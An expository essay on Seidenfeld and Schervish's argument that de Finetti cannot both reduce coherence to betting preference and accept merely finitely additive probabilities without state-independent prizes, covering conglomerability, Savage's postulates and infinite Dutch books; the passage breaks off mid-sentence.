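# Seidenfeld and Schervish on finite additivity and sure loss in Dutch book arguments

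## What is finite additivity, and why did de Finetti think it was enough?

A probability function is finitely additive if, for any finite number of incompatible events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. For example, if a die has probability 1/6 of landing on five and 1/6 of landing on six, it has probability 1/3 of landing on five or six. Countable additivity extends this rule to an infinite sequence of incompatible events, one for each positive integer. Andrei Kolmogorov included countable additivity in his 1933 axioms, and nearly all probability theory since then has kept it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) rejected it as a general requirement. According to *Finite Additivity versus Countable Additivity* (Bingham 2010), he held that probabilities are the opinions of particular people, and that all one can ask is that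 a person's opinions be consistent with one another.

De Finetti's test of consistency was the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own credences (degrees of belief) but together lose money whatever happens. In *A Conflict between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book* (1983), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statistician Mark Schervish used betting arguments of this kind against him. Starting from his own definitions, they argued that one cannot both reduce coherent belief to rational preference and count merely finitely additive probabilities (finitely but not countably additive ones) as coherent, unless one introduces prizes worth the same in every state.

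### Prices and sure losses

De Finetti measured belief by prices. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if horse A wins a race and nothing otherwise. If an agent is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at $0.30, then 0.30 is the agent's probability that A wins. De Finetti called such a two-sided price a prevision, and it applies to any gamble X with numerical payoffs. An agent with prevision P(X) accepts any bet with a net gain of c(X − P(X)), where c can be any number. A positive c means buying and a negative c means selling. The probability of an event is the prevision of the gamble that pays 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not.

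Suppose the agent prices tickets on "A wins" at $0.30, "B wins" at $0.20 and "A or B wins" at $0.60. A bookmaker sells the agent the third ticket and buys the first two from the agent.

| Result | Agent buys "A or B" | Agent sells "A" | Agent sells "B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | +0.40 | −0.70 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| B wins | +0.40 | +0.30 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| Neither wins | −0.60 | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.10 |

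The agent loses ten cents on every result. If the price of the combined ticket had been below $0.50, the bookmaker would have reversed the three trades and still won. The agent avoids a sure loss only at $0.50, the price finite additivity requires.

The converse also holds if the collection of events contains the negation of each of its members and the disjunction of any two. If an agent's prices for these events are never negative, equal 1 for the certain event and are finitely additive, then no finite set of bets can guarantee the bookmaker a fixed profit. Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, presents this equivalence as de Finetti's proof that a function need not be countably additive to be a probability.

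### The definition of coherence and its two restrictions

In full, de Finetti's definition runs as follows. An agent's previsions are coherent if, for every finite list of gambles X₁, …, Xₙ and every choice of numbers c₁, …, cₙ,

sup [c₁(X₁ − P(X₁)) + … + cₙ(Xₙ − P(Xₙ))] ≥ 0.

The sum is the agent's total gain, and "sup" is its least upper bound over all possible states, the smallest number that the gain never exceeds. If the bound is negative, say −0.10, the agent loses at least ten cents in every state, which is a uniform sure loss. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2009) gives the definition in the same form. An agent is therefore incoherent only if a bookmaker can use finitely many bets to make the agent lose at least some fixed positive amount in every state.

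Two examples from a footnote in Seidenfeld and Schervish's paper show why de Finetti needed both restrictions. In both, the state is some positive integer i, and the agent gives each integer probability zero but is certain that one of them is the true state.

For the first, suppose the agent sells a $1 ticket on every integer at a price of zero. The agent collects nothing, and the ticket on the true integer pays out, so the agent loses $1 in every state. This uniform sure loss requires infinitely many bets. If the agent sells only finitely many tickets, there are states in which none of them pays and the agent breaks even, so the least upper bound of the gain is zero and the prices do not violate the definition.

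The second example needs only one bet. Let X pay 1/i dollars in state i, so that it pays something in every state. For any positive integer n, X pays more than 1/n dollars only when i is smaller than n. Those finitely many states have a combined probability of zero, so the agent's prevision for X is at most 1/n. Since this holds for every n and X never pays a negative amount, the prevision is zero. The agent will therefore hand over X for nothing and lose 1/i dollars in state i. This loss is certain but has no positive minimum, since it is a cent if i is 100 and a hundredth of a cent if i is 10,000. The least upper bound of the gain is again zero, so the agent is coherent. If de Finetti's definition of incoherence had covered every certain loss, instead of only uniform ones, this single trade would have made the agent incoherent.

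### The fair infinite lottery

De Finetti defended opinions that are finitely but not countably additive with the example of a lottery that has one ticket for each positive integer, in which the agent sees no reason to favour any ticket over any other. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, explains why countable additivity rules out giving every ticket the same probability. It requires the probabilities to sum to one, but they sum to infinity if every ticket has the same positive probability and to zero if every ticket has probability zero.

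Countable additivity also requires the agent to be nearly certain that the winner belongs to a particular finite set of tickets, "perhaps chosen arbitrarily", as de Finetti put it. This is because when an infinite series of probabilities adds up to one, some finite number of its terms adds up to more than 0.99, and some larger finite number to more than 0.999999. De Finetti found it strange that a formal axiom should do this. He thought rules of consistency should restrict how opinions combine, but this one forces an agent with no opinion about the tickets to have favourites. Bartha notes that the philosopher Kevin Kelly has made the same point about science. A countably additive believer must expect that if a universal hypothesis ever meets a counterexample, it is far more likely to do so within some finite stretch of the future than in all the time after that.

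Finite additivity alone allows the fair lottery, and Regazzini describes how to build it. The construction starts with a fair lottery on the first n integers and gives each set of integers the limit of its probability as n grows, wherever that limit exists. The even numbers get 1/2, the multiples of ten get 1/10, and each single integer gets zero. De Finetti had proved that coherent probabilities on some events can always be extended coherently to more events, so the remaining sets can be given probabilities too.

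A common objection is that no physical process could draw an integer fairly, because any real device would favour low numbers. The usual reply is that the lottery concerns credence, not physical chance. Bartha illustrates this with two coins, one with a 0.9 chance of heads and the other with a 0.9 chance of tails. If someone picks one at random, the agent's credence in heads should be 0.5, even though the agent knows that neither coin is fair. Bartha does not think this settles the matter, since the two sides can have the same dispute about how to weigh the possible mechanisms. But de Finetti needed only the modest claim that an agent may treat the tickets alike, and the objection does little to weaken it.

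Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, objects on different grounds. The agent gives probability one to "ticket 1 loses", to "ticket 2 loses" and so on for every integer. Together these statements entail that no ticket wins, which the agent is certain is false. This cannot happen with finitely many premises, because finite additivity alone guarantees that if each premise has probability one, so does the conclusion. Howson considers the failure of this principle in the infinite lottery a real inconsistency, but he has to limit the principle to countably many premises. A point chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being any particular number, so the same failure occurs there with uncountably many premises, and Howson does not want to rule out continuous distributions. He defends this limit by pointing out that measurements only ever locate a quantity within some interval.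 De Finetti drew the opposite lesson from the same comparison. He argued that if equal treatment is acceptable for finitely many tickets and for the points of an interval, it should also be acceptable for countably many tickets.

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet challenged de Finetti's view in 1930, in an exchange of four open letters. Fréchet agreed that countable additivity does not follow from finite additivity. But he proposed to adopt it by definition, as the founders of measure theory had done, and to say that the events in de Finetti's examples have no determinate probability. According to Regazzini, de Finetti replied that probability already has a meaning, which conventions cannot change. He argued that if each of infinitely many events is practically impossible, it either follows or does not follow that their union is too, and anyone who thinks it follows must prove it.

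An agent who sells every ticket for nothing is certain to lose a dollar, and a similar book can be made against any failure of countable additivity. Suppose the agent's probability that at least one event in an infinite sequence occurs exceeds the sum of the events' own probabilities by d. Lopez-Wild shows in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* that an agent who buys a $1 bet on the union and sells one on each separate event loses d dollars up front, and the payoffs then cancel. De Finetti knew of such books but did not accept them as proof that probabilities must be countably additive, because he thought it circular to assume that infinitely many fair bets add up to a fair one.

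### Conglomerability

Dropping countable additivity has a less familiar drawback, which appears when the agent conditions on evidence. A partition is a set of events h₁, h₂, … of which exactly one must occur. A probability function is conglomerable in a partition if, whenever an event's conditional probabilities given each hᵢ all lie between two bounds, its unconditional probability does too. On this principle, someone whose credence in rain would be between 0.6 and 0.7 whatever the barometer read should already have a credence in that range.

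Countably additive probabilities are conglomerable in every countable partition because the probability of an event E is the sum of P(E given hᵢ) × P(hᵢ) over all cells hᵢ. This sum is a weighted average whose weights add up to one, so it cannot fall outside the range of the conditional probabilities P(E given hᵢ). Without countable additivity, the weights may add up to less than one.

The mathematician Lester Dubins found an example in which they do. Let J be 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and let I be a positive integer whose probabilities depend on J:

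P(I = i given J = j) = 2^−(i+j).

If J is 0, the values 1, 2, 3, … of I have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which add up to one. If J is 1, they have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, which add up to only 1/2, although I is still certain to be some integer. The remaining 1/2 is not assigned to any single integer, just as none of the probability is in the fair lottery. Each value of J has probability 1/2, so multiplying the probabilities above by 1/2 gives the joint probabilities.

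| | J = 0 | J = 1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| I = 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| I = 3 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 3/32 |
| Sum over every i | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Probability of the whole column | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Let hᵢ be the event that I = i. Its probability is 2^−(i+1) + 2^−(i+2) = 3 × 2^−(i+2), and these probabilities sum to 3/4 over all i. The conditional probability of J = 1 given hᵢ is 2^−(i+2) divided by 3 × 2^−(i+2), which is 1/3 for every i. This is an ordinary ratio because no hᵢ has probability zero. The agent's credence that J = 1 is 1/2, but it is 1/3 conditional on any value of I. The whole discrepancy comes from the 1/4 of probability missing from the sum over i. Averaging 1/3 over the hᵢ, with a total weight of 3/4, gives 1/4, and the other 1/4 lies entirely with J = 1.

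Dubins had sent de Finetti a starker case, which Howson discusses. An integer comes either from a fair infinite lottery or from a source with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and the agent gives each hypothesis credence 1/2. Any integer that appears had probability zero under the lottery but positive probability under the other source, so the agent becomes certain that the lottery was not the source. De Finetti thought such results are "called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". Howson calls that reply disingenuous, since the agent knows before seeing the integer which hypothesis it will support, yet remains undecided.

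An older example, which de Finetti credited to Paul Lévy, shows the difficulty with adding conglomerability as a further axiom. Let the state be a pair of positive integers (i, j), and let every single pair have probability zero, even conditional on any infinite set of pairs. Given any particular i, only finitely many values of j are less than or equal to it, so the conditional probability that i is smaller than j is one. Given any particular j, only finitely many values of i are smaller than it, so the conditional probability of the same event is zero. Conglomerability in the partition by i would therefore make the event's unconditional probability one, while conglomerability in the partition by j would make it zero.

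### How large the failure can be

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, proved that these examples are typical, and measured how bad the failures get. They start from a known decomposition. Every finitely additive probability P is a weighted mixture

P = αP_C + βP_D, with α + β = 1,

in which P_C is countably additive and P_D is purely finitely additive. The second term means that P_D has no countably additive part left to extract: the only non-negative countably additive function that never exceeds it is zero. The weights are unique. In the fair lottery β is 1, and in the example with I and J it is 1/4.

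Conglomerability can fail by at most the weight β in any countable partition. If P(E) exceeds P(E given hᵢ) by more than b in every cell hᵢ, then multiplying by P(hᵢ) and summing over the cells shows that the probabilities of the events "E and hᵢ" sum to at most P(E) − b. Those events and the negation of E form a countable partition, whose probabilities therefore sum to at most 1 − b. The probabilities in any countable partition sum to at least 1 − β, so b cannot be larger than β. The case where P(E) falls short of the conditional probabilities follows by swapping E for its negation.

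In Dubins's example the gap was 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which is below the ceiling of β = 1/4. Schervish and colleagues also proved that a suitable event and partition can bring the gap as close to β as one likes, and I and J can be used to show this. Let E be the event that J = 1 and I is greater than 10, which has probability 1/4 + 1/4096. The new partition pairs each state (I = k, J = 0) with (I = k + 10, J = 1) and puts the ten leftover states into the first cell. Within a pair, the first state is 2,048 times as probable as the second, so E has a conditional probability of at most 1/2049 in every cell, and the gap is more than 0.249.

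The two halves of the theorem make different assumptions about the domain of P. The decomposition and the ceiling hold on any field of events, a collection closed under negation and finite unions. The result that failures come arbitrarily close to the ceiling assumes a σ-field, which is also closed under countable unions. If P takes infinitely many different values on the σ-field, the partition can consist of cells with positive probability, and conditional probabilities are plain ratios. If P takes only finitely many values, every partition into infinitely many cells contains cells of probability zero, where the ratio is undefined. For that case, the theorem assumes that P covers all subsets of the state space and that conditional probabilities exist given every non-empty event. It also requires that conditioning on B and then on A give the same result as conditioning on both at once. Dubins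 (1975) had shown in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations* that suitable conditional probabilities always exist.

An agent could avoid the theorem's conclusion by declining to have opinions about enough events to make up a σ-field. Schervish and colleagues point out that any finitely additive probability on a smaller field extends to a σ-field, and even to all subsets, so the agent would have to refuse an available extension. De Finetti could not easily refuse it, because he also held that every set should have a probability. Some merely finitely additive probabilities are conglomerable in every partition on a finite list fixed in advance, but this helps little, because under the theorem's assumptions none of them is conglomerable in every countable partition.

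## What did Seidenfeld and Schervish show in 1983?

Failures of conglomerability bear directly on preference. If an agent's probability is merely finitely additive, some wager is typically worth more to the agent overall than it is given any cell of some partition. Seidenfeld and Schervish had written up this result with Joseph Kadane in a 1981 technical report, and in 1983 they used it against two theories that derive probability from preference. These were de Finetti's theory and that of the American statistician Leonard Savage, who in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) also declined to require countable additivity.

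### Savage's postulates and the trouble with prizes

Pawitan and Lee (2021) set out Savage's theory and its postulates in *On rereading Savage*. The theory uses states of the world, consequences, and acts, which assign a consequence to every state. A bet on horse A, for example, assigns $100 to the states in which A wins and nothing to the others. Seven postulates, P1 to P7, restrict how a rational agent may rank acts. Savage proved that for any ranking that satisfies them, there is a probability function on states and a utility function on consequences such that the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. The probability function must be finitely additive but need not be countably additive.

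P1 requires the ranking to be complete and transitive. P2, the "sure-thing principle", requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore states in which they have the same result. Preference "given E" can then be defined by comparing the two acts as if they agreed everywhere outside E. Savage illustrated the idea with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate was going to win, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat was. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the election result. As Pawitan and Lee point out, the story illustrates dominance rather than P2. Dominance is the principle that if one option is no better than another given each cell of a partition, it is no better overall. For finite partitions, dominance follows from P1 and P2.

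A constant act delivers the same prize in every state. Under P3, an agent that prefers the constant act for prize x to the one for prize y must also prefer x to y given any event that matters to its choices. Savage's consequences are supposed to be prizes whose value does not depend on the state, and P3 expresses part of that requirement in terms of preference.

Savage knew that ordinary goods do not meet the requirement. He imagined someone going on a picnic who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. The person prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket on learning that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage concluded that owning a bathing suit is an act rather than a consequence, and that its consequences are things like a swim with friends. But a swim is worth more on a warm day than on a cold one, so the same reasoning applies to it. Savage accepted that what someone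 treats as a consequence in a simplified "small world" is an act with uncertain results in a more detailed one.

### Why P7 needs consequences

The first six postulates settle the agent's preferences among acts with finitely many possible consequences. Savage added P7 to cover acts with infinitely many. Under P7, if act f is no better, given an event B, than each prize that act g might yield in B, with each prize treated as a constant act, then f is no better than g given B. The same rule holds with "no worse" in place of "no better".

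Seidenfeld and Schervish showed that P7 does not follow from P1 to P6 even when the probability is countably additive, so Savage's allowing merely finitely additive probabilities is not the only reason P7 is needed. To see how P7 can fail, let prizes have utilities between 0 and 1, and let a pointer stop at a random place on a dial. An agent values each act at its expected utility plus a bonus, which is the probability of receiving a prize that individually had probability zero. Acts with finitely many prizes earn no bonus, so the agent ranks them by expected utility. But an act whose utility rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 with the pointer's position is worth 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 to this agent, who therefore prefers it to a certain prize of utility 0.6, although every prize the act can yield is worse.

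So Savage needs some principle of this kind, but P7 is available only if there are consequences. Seidenfeld and Schervish therefore considered a substitute, P8, that does not mention consequences. Under P8, if f is no better than g given each cell of any partition, finite or infinite, then f is no better than g overall. This extends the businessman's reasoning to infinitely many cells.

Two bets on Dubins's example refute P8 for an agent whose probability is merely finitely additive. In that example, the probability that J = 1 is 1/2 overall but 1/3 given any particular value of I. The agent risks $1 to win $1 if J = 1 in bet f, and risks $1.20 to win $0.80 if J = 0 in bet g.

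| | If J = 0 | If J = 1 | Expected value overall | Expected value given any value of I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet f | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Bet g | +0.80 | −1.20 | −0.20 | +0.13 |

Given any value of I, g is better than f by about 47 cents, yet overall the agent prefers f by 20 cents. P7 allows this pattern because it compares f with each prize of g separately, and f is worse than the $0.80 gain but better than the $1.20 loss.

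Savage could not adopt P8 and still allow probabilities that are only finitely additive. P8 would make the agent's probability conglomerable in every countable partition. P6 lets the agent divide the states into events of arbitrarily small probability, so the probability takes infinitely many values. By the 1984 theorem, a probability that meets both conditions must be countably additive.

Even with consequences, P7 offers limited protection. Stinchcombe (1997) writes in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* that the failure of countable additivity in Savage's theory leads to two known kinds of paradox. One is the money pump, a series of exchanges on which the agent is bound to lose. In the other, the agent is indifferent between two acts even though one is better in every state. An example of the second is a gamble that pays 1/i dollars in state i, which a coherent agent may give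 away for nothing. P7 implies only that the gamble is no worse than nothing.

### The same wager at two prices

De Finetti began with prices and had no postulate about constant acts, so Seidenfeld and Schervish needed a different argument for his case. Let W be a ticket that pays $1 if an event E occurs. When conglomerability fails, one can choose E and a partition so that W is worth at least k + d overall, with d positive, but at most k given each cell hᵢ. (If the failure runs the other way, the negation of E works instead.) In Dubins's example, E is the event that J = 1, k is 1/3 and d is 1/6. The agent values W at $0.50, but at only $0.33 given any value of I.

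Now let Y be a lottery whose prizes are wagers. If hᵢ is the true cell, Y awards the prize "W given hᵢ". For example, if I is 7, the holder of Y receives a ticket that pays $1 if J = 1, and the agent values that ticket, given that I is 7, at $0.33. The same is true for every other value of I, so the holder always wins something worth $0.33, and it is hard to see how Y could be worth more. But Y pays $1 in exactly the states in which W does, so Y is just W under another description.

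An agent who follows both lines of reasoning will buy W for $0.50 and sell Y for $0.33. The payoffs cancel in every state, so the agent loses about 17 cents.

The book against the fair infinite lottery needed infinitely many bets, and de Finetti rejected it for that reason. Here the agent makes only two trades. The agent uses the infinite partition only to price Y, by comparing the conditional expected values of its prizes, without adding up infinitely many cash bets. This requires the rule that if each prize in a lottery is worth at most k, given that the agent wins it, then the lottery is worth at most k.

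### Is it a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense?

On a strict reading, de Finetti's definition does not make this agent incoherent. Previsions are assigned to gambles, which are functions from states to payoffs. W and Y are the same function, so they have the same prevision, 1/2. An agent who understands this will not sell Y for $0.33, and no finite set of bets at the agent's own prices forces the agent to do so.

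A later paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), supports this reading. It states de Finetti's criterion in a form that includes called-off bets, which are cancelled and the stakes returned if a specified event does not occur. According to the paper, a finitely additive agent whose conditional prices are not conglomerable violates the criterion only if one extends it to combinations of infinitely many bets.

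Dubins's example shows how much depends on that extension. Suppose the agent buys W for $0.50. For each i, the agent also sells for $0.33 a ticket on J = 1 that lapses unless I = i. Exactly one of these sales stands, its payoff cancels that of W, and the agent loses about 17 cents in every state. But if the bookmaker stops after the first ten values of I, the whole package is fair:

- With probability 0.7493, I is at most ten and the agent loses about 17 cents.
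- With probability 0.2502, I is greater than ten and J is 1, so the agent wins 50 cents.
- With probability 0.0005, I is greater than ten and J is 0, so the agent loses 50 cents.

The expected gain is zero. No matter how many integers the bookmaker puts on a finite list, the agent's probability of winning 50 cents stays above 1/4. But if the list contains every integer, the agent doesn't win in any state.

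The 1983 argument therefore depends on whether de Finetti must accept the pricing rule for Y. He accepts it when the prizes are cash. If a gamble never pays more than $0.33, anyone who pays $0.50 for it loses at least $0.17 in every state, which his definition forbids. The reason to extend the rule to prizes that are wagers is the missing consequences. The value of a dollar won on horse A depends on prices, health and much else that the race does not settle. Its value given that A wins is therefore an expected value, like the value of "W given hᵢ". If no prize is free of such dependence, de Finetti has no obvious ground for applying the rule to dollars but not to wagers.

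Pawitan and Lee note that betting arguments need sums that are small relative to the agent's wealth, so that two dollars are worth twice as much as one. But even a small sum can be worth more in some states of the world than in others.

De Finetti could still insist that W and Y are one gamble, that one gamble has one price, and that pricing by cells is unreliable when there are infinitely many cells. That position is consistent, but it makes his own definition of incoherence harder to justify. Anyone who calls an agent incoherent for losing ten cents in every one of infinitely many states is already judging a package of bets cell by cell, with single states as the cells. That judgement is safe if ten cents are worth the same in every state, but if their value is only another conditional expectation, it relies on the kind of reasoning that de Finetti would have to reject for Y.

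The two trades thus do not make a Dutch book by de Finetti's definition. They show that his definition needs prizes of fixed value to rule out sure losses of money without also ruling out agents whose probabilities are only finitely additive.

### The three incompatible claims

Seidenfeld and Schervish conclude that the following cannot all be true:

1. Coherent belief reduces to rational preference, and de Finetti's generalised Dutch book argument sets the standard of coherence.
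2. Merely finitely additive probabilities are coherent.
3. A rational agent's preferences may be free of consequences. That is, there may be no prize whose value to the agent is the same in every state.

Someone who doesn't reduce belief to preference can say that there is nothing wrong with a credence of 1/2 in J = 1 as a belief, whatever problems arise when the agent prices bets by cells. The rules of probability would then need a defence that doesn't rest on betting. De Finetti could hardly accept this, since he defined probability as a price.

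Requiring countable additivity removes the discrepancy between W and Y in every countable partition. It also rules out the fair infinite lottery, which means giving up de Finetti's principle that consistency should not force opinions on an agent who has none. The requirement would also create a difficulty for Savage, whose theory gives a probability to every set of states. If the states are the real numbers and the continuum hypothesis holds, a 1930 theorem of Stanisław Ulam implies that no countably additive probability on all those sets can satisfy P6.

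The remaining option is to insist on consequences, which lets de Finetti and Savage keep finite additivity and explain why dollars differ from wagers. But both presented their theories as weak, "accommodating all but self-defeating desires", as Seidenfeld and Schervish put it. Someone who values every good thing differently in different circumstances does not seem to have self-defeating desires, yet the theory would no longer cover that person. Seidenfeld and Schervish do not say which of the three claims should be given up.

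### How scarce are consequences?

How hard it is to insist on consequences depends on how many of them a theory requires, and Savage's requires a great many. We can try to give a prize a fixed value by describing it more fully, as Savage did when he replaced the bathing suit with the swim. But his theory also assumes that each consequence could be the result of a constant act, and the fuller the description, the stranger that act becomes. For example, a constant act would have to provide a swim with friends even in states where the picnic is miles from any water.

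Gaifman and Liu (2018) rebuilt Savage's system in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* to reduce this burden. They found that if the theory assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, it needs just two constant acts that the agent values differently. This seems enough to answer the argument about W and Y. If we call the two prizes 1 and 0, the agent can price a ticket on any event in these units. W and Y then yield the same prize in each state, so they have the same price. The third claim is easier to give up if the theory needs just two fixed prizes than if every outcome must be a fixed prize.

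It is harder to tell which prizes they are. Seidenfeld and Schervish took up this problem with Kadane in "State-dependent Utilities", which appears with the 1983 paper in the part of their 1999 collection called "The Truth About Consequences". Their example is an agent who bets in both dollars and yen. To use simple numbers, suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if candidate A wins an election and 200 yen if candidate B wins. The agent pays $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if A wins, which suggests a credence of 1/2 that A will win.

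The same agent's prices for yen suggest a different probability. A ticket for 100 yen if A wins is also worth $0.50, because 100 yen will be worth a dollar then. A ticket for 100 yen if B wins is worth only $0.25. The agent would therefore pay $0.75 for a guaranteed 100 yen. The ticket on A costs two-thirds of that, so the agent's probability that A wins, measured in yen, is 2/3.

Both sets of prices are coherent, and they express the same preferences. The agent's credence is 1/2 if dollars are worth the same whoever wins, and 2/3 if yen are. P3 does not rule out either credence, because it constrains only the order of prizes, and this agent prefers more dollars to fewer, and more yen to fewer, in either state.

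This makes insisting on consequences harder to defend than it first appears. To answer the argument about W and Y, de Finetti would have to say that some prize has a fixed value. If the agent's preferences cannot identify that prize, they cannot determine the agent's probabilities either. In that case, the reduction of belief to preference is incomplete even for an agent who has consequences.

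## Does a loss from infinitely many bets show that an agent is irrational?

In Dubins's example, a bookmaker who can combine infinitely many bets can make the agent lose about 17 cents in every state. But that book used prices the agent considers exactly fair, and an agent who is indifferent to a bet may simply decline it. The bookmaker can remove this excuse by offering slightly better prices. The agent's credence that J = 0 is 1/2 overall, but 2/3 given any particular value of I. The bookmaker offers the following bets:

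- The agent pays $0.47 for a ticket that pays $1 if J = 1.
- For each positive integer i, the agent pays about $0.637 for a ticket that pays $1 if J = 0, called off unless I = i.

The agent values the first ticket at $0.50 and each of the others, given that it stands, at about $0.667, so every bet is strictly favourable. But exactly one of the called-off bets stands in any given state, so the agent pays about $1.107 for two tickets that together return exactly $1.

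| | If J = 1 | If J = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on J = 1 | +0.530 | −0.470 |
| The called-off bet that stands | −0.637 | +0.363 |
| Total | −0.107 | −0.107 |

Schervish and colleagues proved in 2014 that a book of this form exists whenever conglomerability fails in a countable partition. Unlike the argument about W and Y, theirs doesn't require anyone to price the same wager in two ways.

By the agent's own valuations, the ticket on J = 1 and the first ten called-off bets have a combined expected profit of about 5.2 cents. Each further bet raises the expected profit slightly, towards a limit of 5.25 cents. But all the called-off bets together have the same payoffs as a plain ticket on J = 0 that costs $0.637 and that the agent values at only $0.50. So the agent would accept any finite number of these bets but refuse all of them together. The loss shows irrationality only if someone who finds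 each bet favourable must also accept them all together.

### De Finetti's charge of circularity

De Finetti denied that infinitely many fair bets must make a fair package, because assuming this amounts to assuming countable additivity. Suppose an agent sells a $1 ticket on each of infinitely many incompatible events. The agent collects the sum of their probabilities and owes $1 if one of them occurs. The package is fair only if that sum equals the probability that one of them occurs, which is what countable additivity requires. An argument for countable additivity is therefore circular if it assumes that the package is fair.

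The same complaint applies to finite books. In the horse race, calling a $0.30 ticket on A and a $0.20 ticket on B a fair package amounts to pricing "A or B" at $0.50, which is finite additivity. De Finetti therefore needed a reason to accept finite packages but not infinite ones.

Howson, in a paper published posthumously in 2024, describes de Finetti's reason. De Finetti called the assumption that fair bets add up to a fair package "the hypothesis of rigidity with respect to risk". He admitted that it is strictly false, since people are averse to risk and may dislike a combination of bets they would accept separately. But he thought it was close enough to the truth for a few small bets, and the arguments for finite additivity and the multiplication rule need at most three.

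This does not explain why the agent in Dubins's example should refuse the infinite package, because only two of the bets are ever in force and the sums are about a dollar. Many finite books carry more risk.

Preference theories such as Savage's offer a better defence. As Howson notes, these theories need a separate continuity assumption to derive countable additivity. Finite additivity follows without it, so de Finetti could treat finite packages of bets as fair without having to treat infinite ones the same way. This defence leaves the finite Dutch book intact but almost redundant, because the axioms that justify adding up the bets already imply finite additivity. It also reintroduces Savage's requirement that prizes have fixed value.

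Howson himself suggested that the infinite book may be little, if any, more questionable than the finite ones. In earlier work he had sided with de Finetti and blamed the paradoxes on conditionalisation, the rule that an agent who learns something should adopt their earlier credences conditional on it. In his last paper he called this solution "a strategy of despair" and rejected the fair infinite lottery instead. He based this on a principle he named "C-minus", which says that if countably many premises each have probability one, so does any conclusion that follows from them. The principle does not rely on betting, and it is weaker than countable additivity, which he left as an open question.

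C-minus rules out the fair lottery, but it does not protect the agent in the example with I and J. Every pair of values has a positive probability there, so any event that leaves out even one pair has a probability below one. Only the certain event has probability one, so the agent's credences satisfy the rule trivially, and someone who follows Howson's advice can still lose 10.7 cents.

### McGee's book against countable additivity

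If every infinite book were a sign of irrationality, countable additivity would not be enough to avoid the charge. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee constructed an infinite book against an agent with ordinary, countably additive credences about a fair coin. Lopez-Wild gives the payoffs, in pounds, for a coin that someone tosses until it lands tails:

| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Bet 5 | Total |
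|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +80 | −80 | −1 |

Each bet has an expected profit of £1. On the second, for example, the agent loses £4 with probability 1/2 and wins £12 with probability 1/4. But whenever the agent wins a bet, they lose the same amount or slightly more on the next one, so they end up losing £1 overall no matter when tails first appears. If tails never appears, the agent loses £1 on the first bet and the others are void.

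McGee's book requires stakes that grow without limit. After ten bets, the agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being £11,263 ahead and otherwise loses £1, which gives an expected profit of £10. Each further bet roughly doubles the prize and halves the chance of winning it. In Dubins's example, the prize stays at 53 cents for any finite number of bets. A limit on stakes therefore rules out McGee's book but not the one against the finitely additive agent.

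### Eve's apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003) that infinite books have no force, whether or not stakes are limited. They think the best case for taking Dutch books seriously relies on what they call the Bet Agglomeration Principle, under which an agent who judges each bet in a package favourable is committed to judging the package favourable.

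They reject the principle because of a similar case that does not involve chance. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She is better off taking piece 1, whatever else she takes. If she takes finitely many other pieces, she gets more apple without being expelled, and if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway. The same is true of every other piece, but taking them all would be a disaster because she would be expelled.

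If Eve chooses all at once, she should take some large finite number of pieces, although no number is best. If she decides piece by piece, what she should do depends on whether she can commit herself in advance. If she can't, and she is sure no choice will influence the later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece. In their view, she suffers because she cannot commit herself, and she has not chosen irrationally.

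The agent in Dubins's example has preferences with the same structure. Accepting more bets is always better as long as the number is finite, but accepting all of them is worse than accepting none. On this view, an agent who can choose a package of bets should choose a large finite one.

But the apple differs from the bets, because expulsion is a penalty for taking infinitely many pieces, and no part of it comes from any single piece. The package of bets has no such penalty, since its payoff in each state is the sum of the payoffs of two bets. So the apple shows that good deals can make a bad package when the package has its own penalty, but not whether they can when payoffs simply add up. McGee's Dutch book shows that they can, but only with unlimited stakes.

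Arntzenius and colleagues describe a version of the fair infinite lottery with limited stakes. The archangel Gabriel thinks God will pick one of infinitely many planets fairly. For each planet n, he agrees to pay Satan $2 if God picks it and to receive 1/2ⁿ dollars if not. Each bet favours Gabriel, but his winnings total less than $1, so he always loses more than $1 overall. Someone who thinks a certain loss shows that Gabriel's credences are irrational has no reason to change their mind here, because credences of this kind are in dispute.

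### Which infinite packages should count?

Another response to McGee is to let the bookmaker use some infinite packages but not others. In lecture notes from 2003, the statistician David Freedman allowed limits of finite packages if the gains and losses along the way stay within a fixed bound. Let φₙ be the agent's total gain from the first n bets:

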